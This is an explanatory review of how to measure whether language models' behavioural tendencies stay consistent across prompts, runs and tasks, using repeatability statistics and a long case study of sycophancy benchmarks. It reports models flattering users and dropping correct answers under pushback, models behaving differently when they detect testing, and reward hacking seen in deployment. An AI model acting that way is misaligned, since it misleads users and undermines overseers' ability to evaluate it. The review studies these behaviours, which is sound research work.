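# Measuring whether language models' behavioral tendencies stay consistent across contexts

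## What it means for a model's behavior to be consistent

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly estimating what is likely to come next. People who use these programs tend to describe them as they would describe colleagues, saying that one flatters its users, another is cautious, and a third cooperates when it could cheat. Each description implies that the model will behave the same way in other conversations, but it may not. For example, a model that avoids risk in a question about a lottery may take large risks in a question about investments. In that case, "cautious" describes little more than how it answered the lottery question.

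A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as taking risks. Observers infer it from behavior, without assuming any feelings or intentions. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang et al., 2024) likewise defines a model's traits in terms of its inputs and outputs, without reference to its internal states.

### How a prompt becomes an answer

A language model divides its input text, called the prompt, into tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Each answer is called a run, and two runs of the same prompt can differ in a single word or in the decision the model makes. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of token. At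 temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the answer should never vary. Ward and colleagues rely on this in some of their experiments but concede that it is not strictly true.

A prompt fixes a distribution of possible answers, so any score for a model's behavior has a distribution too. Ward and colleagues asked three OpenAI models 100 yes-or-no questions about attitudes to LGBTQ people, repeating the set 100 times. GPT-4's scores clustered more tightly than those of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. They reshuffled the questions between rounds, so the spread in scores reflects both question order and chance in the answers.

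Training shapes the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. Developers first train a model on a large body of text to predict the next token. A model with only this training, called a base model, continues text and does not reliably respond to it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows one treating an instruction as a passage to complete. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on instructions paired with example answers, which changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its probabilities. Preference training adds information about which answer a person likes better (*Large Language Models*, 2026). Both steps make the model more likely to give some kinds of answer. If a released model habitually agrees with its users, that habit is one such tendency, and the next release may lack it. It therefore makes sense to treat each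 released version, at its default settings, as one subject of study.

### Why people want to predict across settings

The context of a behavior is whatever surrounds it, such as the wording of the prompt, the answer format, the role, the task and the earlier conversation. Developers can test a model only in contexts they construct or collect, and users then supply millions of others. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why the usual tests, at OpenAI and elsewhere, are poor at predicting how a model will behave after release. The tests may cover too few uses, they favor prompts chosen because they cause trouble, and models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

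Their alternative starts from real conversations with an older model. They remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and let the new model write the next reply. Across 60 pairings of a type of misbehavior with a model release, the predicted and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some predictions were far off. For "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (scoring well by a route the developers did not intend), the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, while the rate in live traffic was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the live one, such as in how tools behaved, even though the model was the same and the users' messages were real.

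### A measure from the study of animals

Biologists who study individual differences in animals can't use questionnaires, so they observe the same animals several times and look for differences that recur. For example, they check whether a bird that explores more than its neighbors this month also explores more than they do next month. On this approach, a trait is a lasting difference between individuals, so finding one requires at least two subjects and at least two observations of each.

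The standard measure is repeatability, which Bell, Hankison and Laskowski (2009), in *The repeatability of behaviour*, define as the fraction of behavioral variation that is due to differences between individuals:

R = V_among / (V_among + V_within)

V_among is the variance among individuals. V_within is the variance of one individual's behavior from one observation to the next. R equals 1 when individuals differ and each repeats itself exactly. R equals 0 when knowing which individual is being observed doesn't help predict its behavior.

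Bell and colleagues pooled 759 estimates from 114 studies of 98 species and found an average repeatability (R) of 0.37. Aggression and habitat selection were among the more repeatable behaviors, and migration and mate preference were among the less repeatable. Biologists thus speak of animal personality even when well over half of the variation lies within individuals. The same figure would be a misleading pass mark for language models. An animal may be hungrier or older at the second observation, whereas a model's weights are identical on two runs of a prompt, so a high R on repeated prompts is easy to get.

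The animal figure also does not cover changes of context. Bell and colleagues note that repeatability ideally refers to one behavior through time, and that consistency across situations is separate. A study of wild crickets supports this distinction. Shyness, activity and exploration in the laboratory had repeatabilities of 0.25 to 0.32, close to the usual range, but laboratory behavior predicted only some aspects of behavior in the wild (*Behaviour in captivity predicts some aspects of natural behaviour, but not others*).

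Nakagawa, Westneat and colleagues stress in *Understanding different types of repeatability and intra-class correlation* that repeatability is also relative: it reflects how much individuals differ compared with the total variation, not how steady each one is in absolute terms. Suppose three models all score 50, 52 and 48 on three runs. Every score is within two points of the model's mean, but R is 0 because the models do not differ from one another. Developers often train language models by similar methods, so R may be low for a set of closely related models simply because they are alike, and adding one model that behaves very differently can raise it sharply.

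### A worked example

Three hypothetical models, A, B and C, answer a set of questions, each offering a safe option and a risky one. Each model's score is the percentage of risky options it chooses. An experimenter runs the same prompt three times.

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 22 | 18 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 52 | 48 | 50 |
| C | 80 | 78 | 82 | 80 |

The spread of the three means slightly overstates V_among, because chance alone would make the means differ a little. *Unrepeatable Repeatabilities* (Lessells and Boag, 1987) sets out the standard correction, which begins with two quantities called mean squares.

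- Within models: each model's scores lie 0, 2 and 2 points from its mean, so the squared deviations add up to 8 per model and 24 in all. Nine scores less three means leave 6 degrees of freedom, and the mean square is 24 / 6 = 4. This is V_within.
- Among models: the means lie 30, 0 and 30 points from the overall mean of 50, and the squares add up to 1,800. Dividing by 2 (the number of models less one) and multiplying by 3 (the runs per model) gives 2,700.
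- V_among = (2,700 − 4) / 3 ≈ 898.7.
- R = 898.7 / (898.7 + 4) ≈ 0.996.

Almost all the variation is between the models. The experimenter then keeps the underlying choice the same but presents it differently, for example as a bet, an investment and a medical treatment.

| Model | Bet | Investment | Treatment | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| C | 80 | 45 | 40 | 55 |

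- Within models: the squared deviations add up to 800 for A, 350 for B and 950 for C, which makes 2,100. The mean square is 2,100 / 6 = 350.
- Among models: the means lie about 6.7, 1.7 and 8.3 points from the overall mean of 46.7. The squares add up to about 116.7, and 116.7 / 2 × 3 = 175.
- V_among = (175 − 350) / 3 ≈ −58.3.

A true variance cannot be negative. The estimate falls below zero because the three means are closer together than the scatter within models would predict, even if the models had no lasting differences. The formula gives R = −0.2, which counts as 0. Three models in three framings are far too few to rule out a lasting difference, but these scores give no evidence of one. Model A makes risky choices more often than the other two when the question is about an investment, but anyone who had seen only the repeated prompt would have been very confident that A was the cautious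 model.

Lessells and Boag found several published papers that had put mean squares into the repeatability formula instead of the variances. In the framing example, this mistake gives 175 / (175 + 350) = 0.33, which is close to the animal average even though the data show no lasting difference. The same mistake had raised the repeatability of female sparrowhawks' laying dates from 0.23 to 0.64.

### Level, order and profile

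"The model is consistent" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

Consistency can mean that a model's score stays at the same level across contexts. For example, A might make about 20 percent risky choices in every framing. This claim can be tested on a single model. Averaging over several models can hide changes in one model's score. The mean of the three models is 50 for the bet and 45 for both the investment and the treatment, which looks steady, but A's score triples between the bet and the investment.

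Consistency can mean that models keep their order across contexts, so that the most cautious model in one context is still the most cautious in another. Researchers usually measure the degree of this rank-order consistency by correlating the models' ranks in the two contexts. Models can keep their order even when their scores change a lot. Suppose three models score 40, 50 and 60 in one framing, 15 points more in a second and 15 points less in a third. Their order never changes, yet R is only 0.10, because the shared rise and fall counts as variation within each model. Researchers therefore need to look at the scores themselves before concluding from a low R that the models have swapped places. Fuller analyses split the variation among several sources and remove the shared shift.

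Finally, consistency can mean that a model's behavioral profile, its scores on several behaviors taken together, keeps its shape. A model might flatter often, refuse sometimes and gamble rarely in every context, even if all three rates go up and down. *Stick to your role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how this differs from rank order: whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does is a question of rank order, while whether he always values tradition more than benevolence is a question of profile. The study gave 21 language models a questionnaire on ten personal values after short conversations on five unrelated topics, such as chess or a joke. With no character to play, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct kept much the same ordering of values from topic to topic (an average correlation of 0.84), and Llama-2-70b-chat kept it far less well (0.47). These are questionnaire answers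 from models now several generations old, so the method matters more than the numbers. A stable profile can also fail to distinguish models. If every model refuses requests for weapons more often than requests for recipes, they will all have the same steady profile on those two behaviors.

In people, average trait scores, rank order and individual profiles can differ in how stable they are. Nguyen, Syed and DeYoung (2022), in *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits*, followed an initial group of 259 college students through four rounds of personality questionnaires over about a year and a half. The group's average scores hardly changed, while the students' rank order and individual profiles changed much more.

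Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) combine several of these ideas in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, a study of models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. They computed 318 features of behavior and language from the work records of 80 models, then subtracted the average effect of each task and of the software around the model. A feature then had to pass three tests: similar scores from two random halves of a model's records on a task, an average correlation of at least 0.3 between models' scores on different tasks, and a ratio of variances (the same ratio as R) of at least 0.10. Only 79 features passed, even though the thresholds are lenient enough to admit a feature with nine tenths of its remaining variation within models.

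The tests of a disposition form a rough order of difficulty, according to how much changes between the observation and the prediction:

1. Repeat the same prompt. Only chance varies, and a model whose score jumps about at this stage has no steady score to compare with anything else.
2. Change the wording or the answer format and keep the question. A lean toward, say, whichever option comes first can pass for a disposition until someone reorders the options.
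3. Change the model's role, for example from making a decision to advising someone else on it.
4. Change the task, so that the same supposed disposition has to appear in different behavior.
5. Predict behavior from self-report, the model's answers to questions about its own tendencies. Zhao and colleagues reduced their 79 features to six broad factors and compared them with the models' self-reported scores on the Big Five, the standard five dimensions of human personality. The correlations averaged 0.11 in size, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

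## Choosing a behavior to score: the case of sycophancy

Every test in that sequence scores a behavior, but one name may cover several behaviors. Sycophancy is a useful case because researchers have measured it in many ways. In everyday English, the word means insincere flattery of someone with power. Language model researchers use it more loosely to mean a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and they mostly don't consider motives.

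Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers. They sorted the behaviors by target (the user's claims and opinions, or the user as a person) and by whether the model shows them openly or through tone, framing and omission. Forty-four papers covered models contradicting a correct answer to match a user's mistake. Twelve covered open praise of the user's abilities or character, and only one covered subtler forms of this, such as quietly lowering the standard of feedback. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, 94.3 percent of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The experts disagreed about which behaviors count. They broadly accepted selective framing in favor of a user's opinion as sycophancy but were split over softened criticism.

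This disagreement would matter little if models that showed one of these behaviors also showed the others, because a tester could then measure whichever was easiest. If they don't, a score for one behavior supports claims only about that behavior.

### Four ways of scoring it

The most common method checks whether a model gives up a correct answer under pushback. For example, a model answers that 18 − 12 is 6, the user says this seems wrong, and the model switches to 5. *SycEval*, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) by Fanous and colleagues (2025), applies this method to mathematics and medical questions. Its objections come in four strengths: a bare objection, a claim of expertise, an invented justification and a fake citation. ChatGPT-4o, Claude-Sonnet and Gemini-1.5-Pro behaved sycophantically in 58.19 percent of cases. But about three quarters of those cases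 were "progressive", meaning the model moved to the correct answer. The harmful kind, called "regressive", made up 14.66 percent of all cases.

Perez and colleagues (2022) instead scored agreement with opinions. A user gives a short biography that reveals some beliefs, then asks a question with two possible answers. For example, a lifelong supporter of small government might ask whether the state should do more or less. The score is the share of replies that match the user's side, so 50 percent is neutral. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that such prompts may make it hard to tell sycophancy from personalization, which many users want.

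*ELEPHANT*, by Cheng and colleagues, tests whether models excessively protect the user's self-image. Some of its prompts come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who behaved badly. A reply counts as sycophantic if it validates the user's feelings, avoids giving direct guidance, or accepts the user's account of the problem without challenge, and the benchmark scores each behavior separately. Across 11 models, the models' replies protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than human replies did.

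The same benchmark also tests whether a model conforms on moral dilemmas. The model reads one party's account of a dispute and gives a one-word verdict on whether the writer was in the wrong, then does the same with the other party's account. If the model clears both writers, the scoring treats this as siding with whoever is speaking. But a model that rarely blames anyone would also clear both, so a tester should check how often it finds fault at all. Comparing moral with factual conformity also requires enough questions of each kind, and *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) acknowledges that its own comparison rests on 78 moral dilemmas and only 17 factual items.

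All four methods must allow for cases where agreement is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's free-text answers) to first decide whether the user's claim is valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify. The judge then flags a reply only if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correction.

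The choice of method can change which model appears most sycophantic. Ye and colleagues note that *SycEval* ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while *ELEPHANT* ranked Gemini as the least. This is limited evidence, because *SycEval* compared only three models, and their rates differed by less than six points. Releases within a model family can also differ. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) ranked a later release, Gemini 3.1 Pro, among the most validating of ten models when users described personal and work conflicts.

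### Separate mechanisms inside a model

Some researchers have looked for an answer inside the models. A model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. If those numbers differ consistently between replies that show a behavior and replies that don't, the difference between the two averages defines a direction:

w = (average with the behavior) − (average without it)

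*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) computed such directions for three behaviors. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and in genuine agreement it repeats a true one. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the answer is right. The study used only questions that the model answered correctly when no user offered an opinion, so that a model that didn't know the answer would not be counted as sycophantic.

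In the early layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, but the two directions partly realigned from layer 30 onward. The praise direction's similarity to both stayed below 0.2 throughout.

They then changed one behavior at a time by adding a multiple of its direction to the model's internal numbers while it generated text. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model repeat false claims far more often and left genuine agreement and praise nearly unchanged. Adding the praise direction produced praise with little effect on either kind of agreement. Subtracting the genuine-agreement direction reduced agreement with true claims and hardly affected the other two behaviors. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct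 and Qwen3-4B-Instruct showed the same pattern, with some smaller side effects.

This is good evidence that agreement and praise can be changed separately. The split between the two kinds of agreement is harder to interpret because they differ only in whether the user's claim is true. The later layers may be representing truth as well as, or instead of, two kinds of agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

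*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, July 2026) divided agreement into three modes: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval and to avoid conflict. The researchers tested a Gemma-2 model on 948 situations involving social pressure. Each situation appeared once with a neutral instruction and once with each of three persona prompts, which tell a model to take on a character or trait. A classifier given only the replies identified the mode 57.8 percent of the time. A linear classifier given the model's internal activations separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onward.

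The text classifier was a language model choosing among five labels, so guessing would have scored about 20 percent. It did well on approval-seeking replies (72.0 percent) but no better than guessing on conflict-avoiding ones (18.7 percent). Layer 14 was the earliest layer that Jain and colleagues examined, so "from layer 14 onward" means every layer they tested. Because each mode had its own persona prompt, the internal classifier could have succeeded by detecting the prompt. They therefore repeated the test without persona prompts, using situations that created the different pressures by themselves, and the classifier still scored 96.7 percent at layer 18. The persona prompts therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the classifier may have been detecting what kind of situation the model was in.

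The study also found that all three modes shared a dominant direction and differed only in weaker components. When Jain and colleagues removed the components specific to a mode, the model's output changed by less than 7 percent.

### Whether the behaviors go together across models

Behaviors produced by separate mechanisms inside a model can still be correlated across models. A surgeon can lengthen a person's leg without changing the arms, yet people with long legs tend to have long arms, because the same genes and childhood nutrition affect both. Similarly, training a model on example conversations full of eager, agreeable replies might increase both praise and false agreement. To test for such a link, researchers need a between-model correlation, which measures whether models that score higher on one behavior also score higher on another.

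Syco-bench is one of the few direct comparisons. It has four tests: how far a model sides with the user over a friend in an argument, how far its position follows the user's, how much it favors an idea because the user proposed it, and how readily it goes along with delusions. Models' scores differed substantially within each test but were only weakly correlated across tests. *PARROT* (2025), a later benchmark, reports that these correlations were below 0.3.

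Weak correlations can also come from noisy tests. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' repeatabilities. If each test had a repeatability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would show up as 0.3. Low correlations are therefore evidence against a single disposition only if each test gives similar results when repeated. The correlations may also be low because some of the tests don't measure sycophancy well, a possibility that Syco-bench's summary mentions.

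Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, report correlations across 14 models and about 42,000 factual questions. Their "sycophancy rate" is the share of correct answers that a model abandons when the user offers a wrong one. Their "regression rate" is the share it abandons when the user offers the *correct* one. The two rates correlated at 0.51. With only 14 models, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.82.

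Even a firm correlation between these two would say little about deference, since a model that drops a correct answer after the user has confirmed it isn't deferring to anyone. More capable models may simply hold on to correct answers better. Accuracy correlated at −0.73 with the sycophancy rate and −0.80 with the regression rate, and the standard formula for removing the influence of a third variable gives:

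(0.51 − 0.73 × 0.80) / √((1 − 0.73²) × (1 − 0.80²)) ≈ −0.18

The positive relationship disappears once accuracy is held constant. This calculation is rough because the sample is small and accuracy may be based partly on the same answers as the two rates. But it shows why testers should compare models of similar ability, or adjust for ability, before treating a correlation between two sycophancy scores as a sign of a single disposition.

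A within-model correlation, which measures whether one model's scores rise and fall together as its prompts or settings change, can give a different answer. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied chatbots that advised people on 30 economic decisions. They measured the share of the chatbots' arguments that supported the user's initial leaning, and how much the chatbots agreed with and flattered the user. When they prompted the chatbots to be more sycophantic, that share rose from 61.9 to 77.3 percent, and both agreement and flattery rose in all 30 tasks. One instruction therefore changed several behaviors together, although Vennemeyer and colleagues could change behaviors of this kind separately. This result doesn't show whether models differ from one another in the same way at their default settings.

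Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from those tasks to 102 other models. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments and, on average, agreed with and flattered the user. This shared tendency is not evidence that the models keep the same rank order across tasks.

In November 2026, Yang, Zehr and colleagues ran three of the benchmarks on three open models at successive stages of training (*Don't Blame The Preferences*). They mainly studied where sycophancy comes from and concluded that most of it is present by the end of instruction tuning, before preference training begins. Their data also show whether the benchmark scores rise and fall together. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers from the base model and from the final release. For *SycEval*, they counted only cases where the model abandoned a correct answer.

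| Benchmark | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SycEval* (giving up correct answers) | 65.9 → 42.6 | 78.4 → 67.9 | 59.0 → 45.7 |
| Perez and colleagues (agreeing with opinions) | 71.4 → 91.7 | 71.6 → 93.5 | 72.1 → 93.5 |
| *ELEPHANT* (protecting self-image) | 41.2 → 74.5 | 52.9 → 86.8 | 47.5 → 74.0 |

In all three models, training reduced the first behavior and increased the other two, a difference that averaging the three scores would have hidden. Part of the decline in the first behavior may have little to do with deference, though, because a base model may drop a correct answer for many other reasons. The decline was also not steady. SmolLM3's rate rose from 24.5 percent just before instruction tuning to 53.4 percent just after it.

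The comparison is fairer from the end of instruction tuning onward, when all the versions can hold a conversation. Over those later stages, all three scores rose for OLMo 3 and all three fell for SmolLM3, though the drop on the opinion test was only 0.1 point. For Tülu 3, agreement with opinions rose by 8.7 points while the other two scores fell. The final releases also rank somewhat similarly across the benchmarks, with OLMo 3 highest on two and tied for highest on the third. Three models are too few to settle whether the benchmarks measure one tendency or several, but the same data can suggest separate behaviors when comparing stages of training and a common tendency when comparing finished models.

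Taken together, these results do not support treating sycophancy as a single disposition. They do not rule out a weak common tendency either.

### Two confounds in a pushback test

Even a single, well-defined behavior can be hard to score. In *SycEval*, Fanous and colleagues compared objections that users raise before the model answers with objections raised afterward. On the mathematics questions, the sycophancy rate was 61.75 percent for early objections and 56.52 percent for late ones, a gap they attributed to timing. In September 2026, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues found in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that the objections also differed in content. At the two weakest levels of objection, the early one named an alternative answer, while the late one said only "I think you are wrong are you sure?"

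They added the missing condition, a late objection in which the user names an answer. This let them vary whether the user named an answer while holding the timing fixed, and vary the timing while holding the naming fixed. They measured the follow rate, the share of replies that match the answer the user is pushing. The table gives the change in this rate in percentage points.

| Model and format | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of objecting early instead of late |
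|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free text | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free text | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

For Qwen2.5-3B, the original comparison would show early objections raising the follow rate by 31.4 points, but this combines a 45.7-point increase from naming an answer with a 14.3-point decrease from timing. With naming held fixed, early objections worked less well than late ones in three of the five cases, the opposite of the published finding. The free-text results from Llama-3.1-8B confirm that the problem came from the difference in naming. Naming an answer added 49.5 and 47.5 points at the two weakest strengths, but only a few points at the two strongest, where the original late objection already named one.

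Some increase is expected, because a model that abandons its answer when no alternative is suggested may switch to some other one. Gupta and colleagues also tested small open models, whereas Fanous and colleagues tested commercial ones, so these numbers can't be used to correct the published rates.

The other confound is the instruction that tells the model how to format its reply so that software can grade it. *SycEval* puts this instruction in the user's objection. Gupta and colleagues compared putting it there with putting it in the original question, using 36 multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered correctly. Putting it in the question raised the rate of giving in by 19.0 points for Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points for Qwen3-4B. The two instructions were worded slightly differently, so position may not explain all of this. In free text, where they moved the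 instruction without rewording it, the rate fell by 5.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and stayed about the same for Qwen3-4B.

Because the effect differs between models, a benchmark that uses one fixed position can change the ranking as well as the overall rate.

### Format, rater and number of scores

**Forced choice or free text.** In a forced-choice test, the model picks from fixed options, so software can score the result without a judge. In some versions, the model doesn't have to write anything. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) gives a model two ready-made replies, one sycophantic and one not, and computes the average log-probability of each reply's tokens. Averaging keeps a reply from scoring lower just because it is long. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts on which the sycophantic reply has the higher average. This method suits languages in which models write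 poorly, because bad grammar could distort the scoring of free text. The drawback is that the model might never have written either reply on its own.

Free text is closer to what users see, and it is the only format in which a model can flatter, hedge or leave out an objection. The two formats can also give very different rates. Qwen3-4B gave up 4.7 percent of its correct answers in the multiple-choice test by Gupta and colleagues and 35.6 percent in the free-text one. The questions also differed, so format doesn't explain the whole gap, but a tester shouldn't assume that one rate can stand in for the other. Forced choice is better for isolating a single cause, such as whether the user names an answer, but a claim about how a model treats its users needs free text.

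Free text needs a human rater or an LLM judge to score it. Sycophancy depends partly on how people perceive a reply, but Batzner and colleagues found that none of the studies they reviewed had measured that perception. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) has since introduced a questionnaire that human raters can use to score uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement separately. People associated obsequiousness with negative views of a chatbot and excitement with positive ones, which is a reason to keep the scores separate.

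Human raters are slow and often disagree. In a check by Conlon and Schwardmann, four research assistants rated 160 conversations. Two assistants agreed on whether the chatbot had raised a given argument 72.9 percent of the time, and the LLM judge agreed with an assistant 79.0 percent of the time. However, the judge gave the standard chatbots an average of 7.5 on a nine-point scale of agreement with the user, while the assistants gave them 5.8. The judge's ratings were still correlated with the human ones. An LLM judge may therefore be good enough for comparing two versions of a chatbot, even if it overestimates how sycophantic both are. LLM judges also have other biases, which matter for questionnaires as well.

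Giving the judge a narrow task helps. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked their judge whether a reply had endorsed a claim that needed correcting, its answer matched that of the majority of human raters on 275 of 299 examples, or about 92 percent.

If a test scores only how often a model yields, a model that never changes its mind gets a perfect result. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* therefore also measures whether a model accepts correct suggestions while resisting wrong ones. A single score that combines several behaviors can also mislead. Unless a tester has shown that models rank in roughly the same order on pushback, opinions and praise, it is safer to report the three separately and name each one, as in "gives up correct answers under pushback".

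When one judge scores two behaviors, the scores may correlate even if the behaviors are unrelated. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Gemini models, reports a correlation of 0.40 between ratings for sycophancy and untruthfulness across 8,830 responses. But the same judge gave both ratings in a single call, and 94 percent of the untruthfulness ratings were at the lowest possible value, so the audit treats the correlation as a pattern within one judge's ratings. A tester who wants to know whether two behaviors are related should score them on separate sets of answers, preferably with different judges.

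## Repeating the same prompt and planning the repetitions

The simplest test of a disposition is to send a model the same prompt many times, in a new conversation each time, and see how often its answer changes. Some researchers have asked the model to make a decision, such as picking an action or giving a verdict, and others have given it questionnaires in which it rates statements about itself. Several of these studies also changed something else between runs, so their figures are harder to compare than they look.

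### Repeated decisions

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) put each moral dilemma to each of four models 100 times at a temperature of 0.7. Each dilemma set many people against few, young against old, or higher status against lower. In 52.4 percent of the 576 pairings of a model with a dilemma, the model chose the same option all 100 times. GPT-4o did this most often (63.9 percent) and Mistral Large least often (32.6 percent). The models also did this in 70.3 percent of the many-against-few cases but only 40.1 percent of the young-against-old ones.

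*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports higher agreement for verdicts on moral scenarios. The steadiest of four models gave identical verdicts across runs in 96.1 percent of scenarios, and DeepSeek did so in 86.6 percent. Two different models agreed with each other only 70.8 percent of the time on average, so the consistency within each model wasn't simply due to easy scenarios. When a model's verdict on a scenario varied from run to run, it was also more likely to flip after the researchers altered the text. A tester can therefore use a few repeats to find the questions a model has no firm answer to.

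In *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, Lee and Park (2026) collected 37,403 observations of 26 models choosing actions in eight Korean-language scenarios from student life. The scenarios had no correct answer. In the main condition, the prompt told the model to sort the information into facts, inferences and emotional signals before choosing. When Lee and Park fixed the sorted information in advance and asked for the next decision ten times, the models almost always chose the same action.

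Decisions were much less stable when the models wrote the record anew. Among 12 newer models, two answers to the same scenario led to different actions 38.5 percent of the time. Pasting the first answer into the second prompt cut this to 6.9 percent, and six of the models never changed their action. Across 19 older models, the rate of changed decisions in this test ranged from 1 to 85 percent. Gemini-2.5-flash gave repeated answers that were very close in meaning (0.97 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1), yet it changed its action in 82 percent of cases when its earlier answer was in the prompt.

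Lee and Park conclude that the instability comes from how a model builds its account of the situation, and hardly at all from chance in the final choice. The near-perfect agreement therefore applies only after the researchers had fixed most of what could vary. The newer models changed their action 8.0 percent of the time when they answered freely, but 41.9 percent of the time when they had to fill in fields such as time, place and participants. The free-form rate is close to the 6.9 percent achieved with the sorting method, which matters because one of the two researchers has applied for patents on that method.

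### Repeated questionnaires

For *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) collected more than two million questionnaire answers from 29 models. One questionnaire covered the Big Five personality traits, and the other manipulative, narcissistic and callous tendencies. The models rated each statement from 1 to 5.

Most of the variation in this study does not come from repeating a prompt. Tosato and colleagues ran nearly all their tests at temperature zero and put the questions in 250 different orders, or reworded each question in 100 ways. Earlier questions and answers usually stayed in the conversation, so a new order meant that each question followed different text. They tested three other influences:

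- **Size.** Larger models' answers varied less. Even so, models with more than 400 billion parameters (internal weights) had standard deviations above 0.3 points on individual questions. Larger models also scored nearer the ends of the scale, where answers have less room to vary.
- **Reasoning.** Answers generally varied more when a model wrote out its reasoning first. These tests used a temperature of 0.6, so each run could follow a different line of argument. Most of the models also assigned higher probabilities to the answers they gave, which means that a confident answer on one run is no guarantee of the same answer on the next.
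- **Conversation history.** Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation steadied the four models with at least 50 billion parameters and unsettled the 19 smaller ones.

Tosato and colleagues' figures don't establish their suggestion that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behavior. A model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time has a standard deviation of 0.3. A trait score averages about nine questions, so if the answers vary independently, the score's standard deviation is only about 0.1. The study also reports the spread of each model's answers but doesn't compare it with the differences between models, which is necessary to calculate repeatability (R). Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that self-report may not capture how instability appears in actual behavior.

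Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, came closer to pure repetition. They gave nine models seven questionnaires on personality, morality and social attitudes, five times each in Chinese and in English. They planned to send each of the 157 questions as a separate request with identical wording, for a total of 14,130 requests. Agreement between runs was high for most models. GPT-5.4 was among the steadiest, and Kimi-K2 was less steady but still fairly consistent.

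Shao and colleagues calculated this reliability across questions, separately for each model. It measures only whether each model's profile is stable, so nine identical models could all have scored perfectly.

In a second test, Shao and colleagues checked whether classifiers could tell the models apart. They trained the classifiers on four of the five rounds and had them identify which model gave each set of answers in the remaining round. Random guessing would be right one time in nine, or 11 percent. The classifiers were right about 81 to 83 percent of the time from the ratings, and 67 to 78 percent from only a record of which questions each model had failed to answer validly after five attempts. The best result using both kinds of information was about 84 percent. Classifiers trained on English and tested on Chinese were right 78 percent of the time, and those trained on Chinese and tested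 on English were right 73 percent of the time.

The models therefore have lasting and distinctive ways of answering questionnaires. But a classifier can identify a model from any regularity in its answers, including a habit of declining questions about feelings, so the identification can be very reliable without revealing much about the model's character.

### Why agreement between runs is weak evidence

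Suppose a tester writes 20 questions and always lists the safe option as A and the risky one as B. One model always answers A, and another always answers B. Over any number of runs, the first looks perfectly cautious, the second looks perfectly reckless, and R equals 1, even though neither model's answers depend on risk. If the tester swapped the options, the first model would look reckless and the second cautious.

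The same problem applies to every other feature of a fixed prompt. A model's reaction to a particular word, the task or the answer format recurs on each run, just as a real disposition would, so high agreement between runs doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

A low temperature can make the agreement look even better. If a model assigns 55 percent probability to the token for the risky option and 45 percent to the token for the safe one, it will choose the risky option on essentially every run at temperature zero. A tester would then see almost complete consistency, even though the model is close to indifferent between the two options.

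Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates the gap with simulated data in which three language models rate 120 pieces of writing. Agreement between runs of the same model and prompt was 0.91 to 0.94, but the figure for how well a single rating would generalize to other suitable prompts and models was 0.74. The models are the raters in this example, but the same reasoning applies when they are the subjects.

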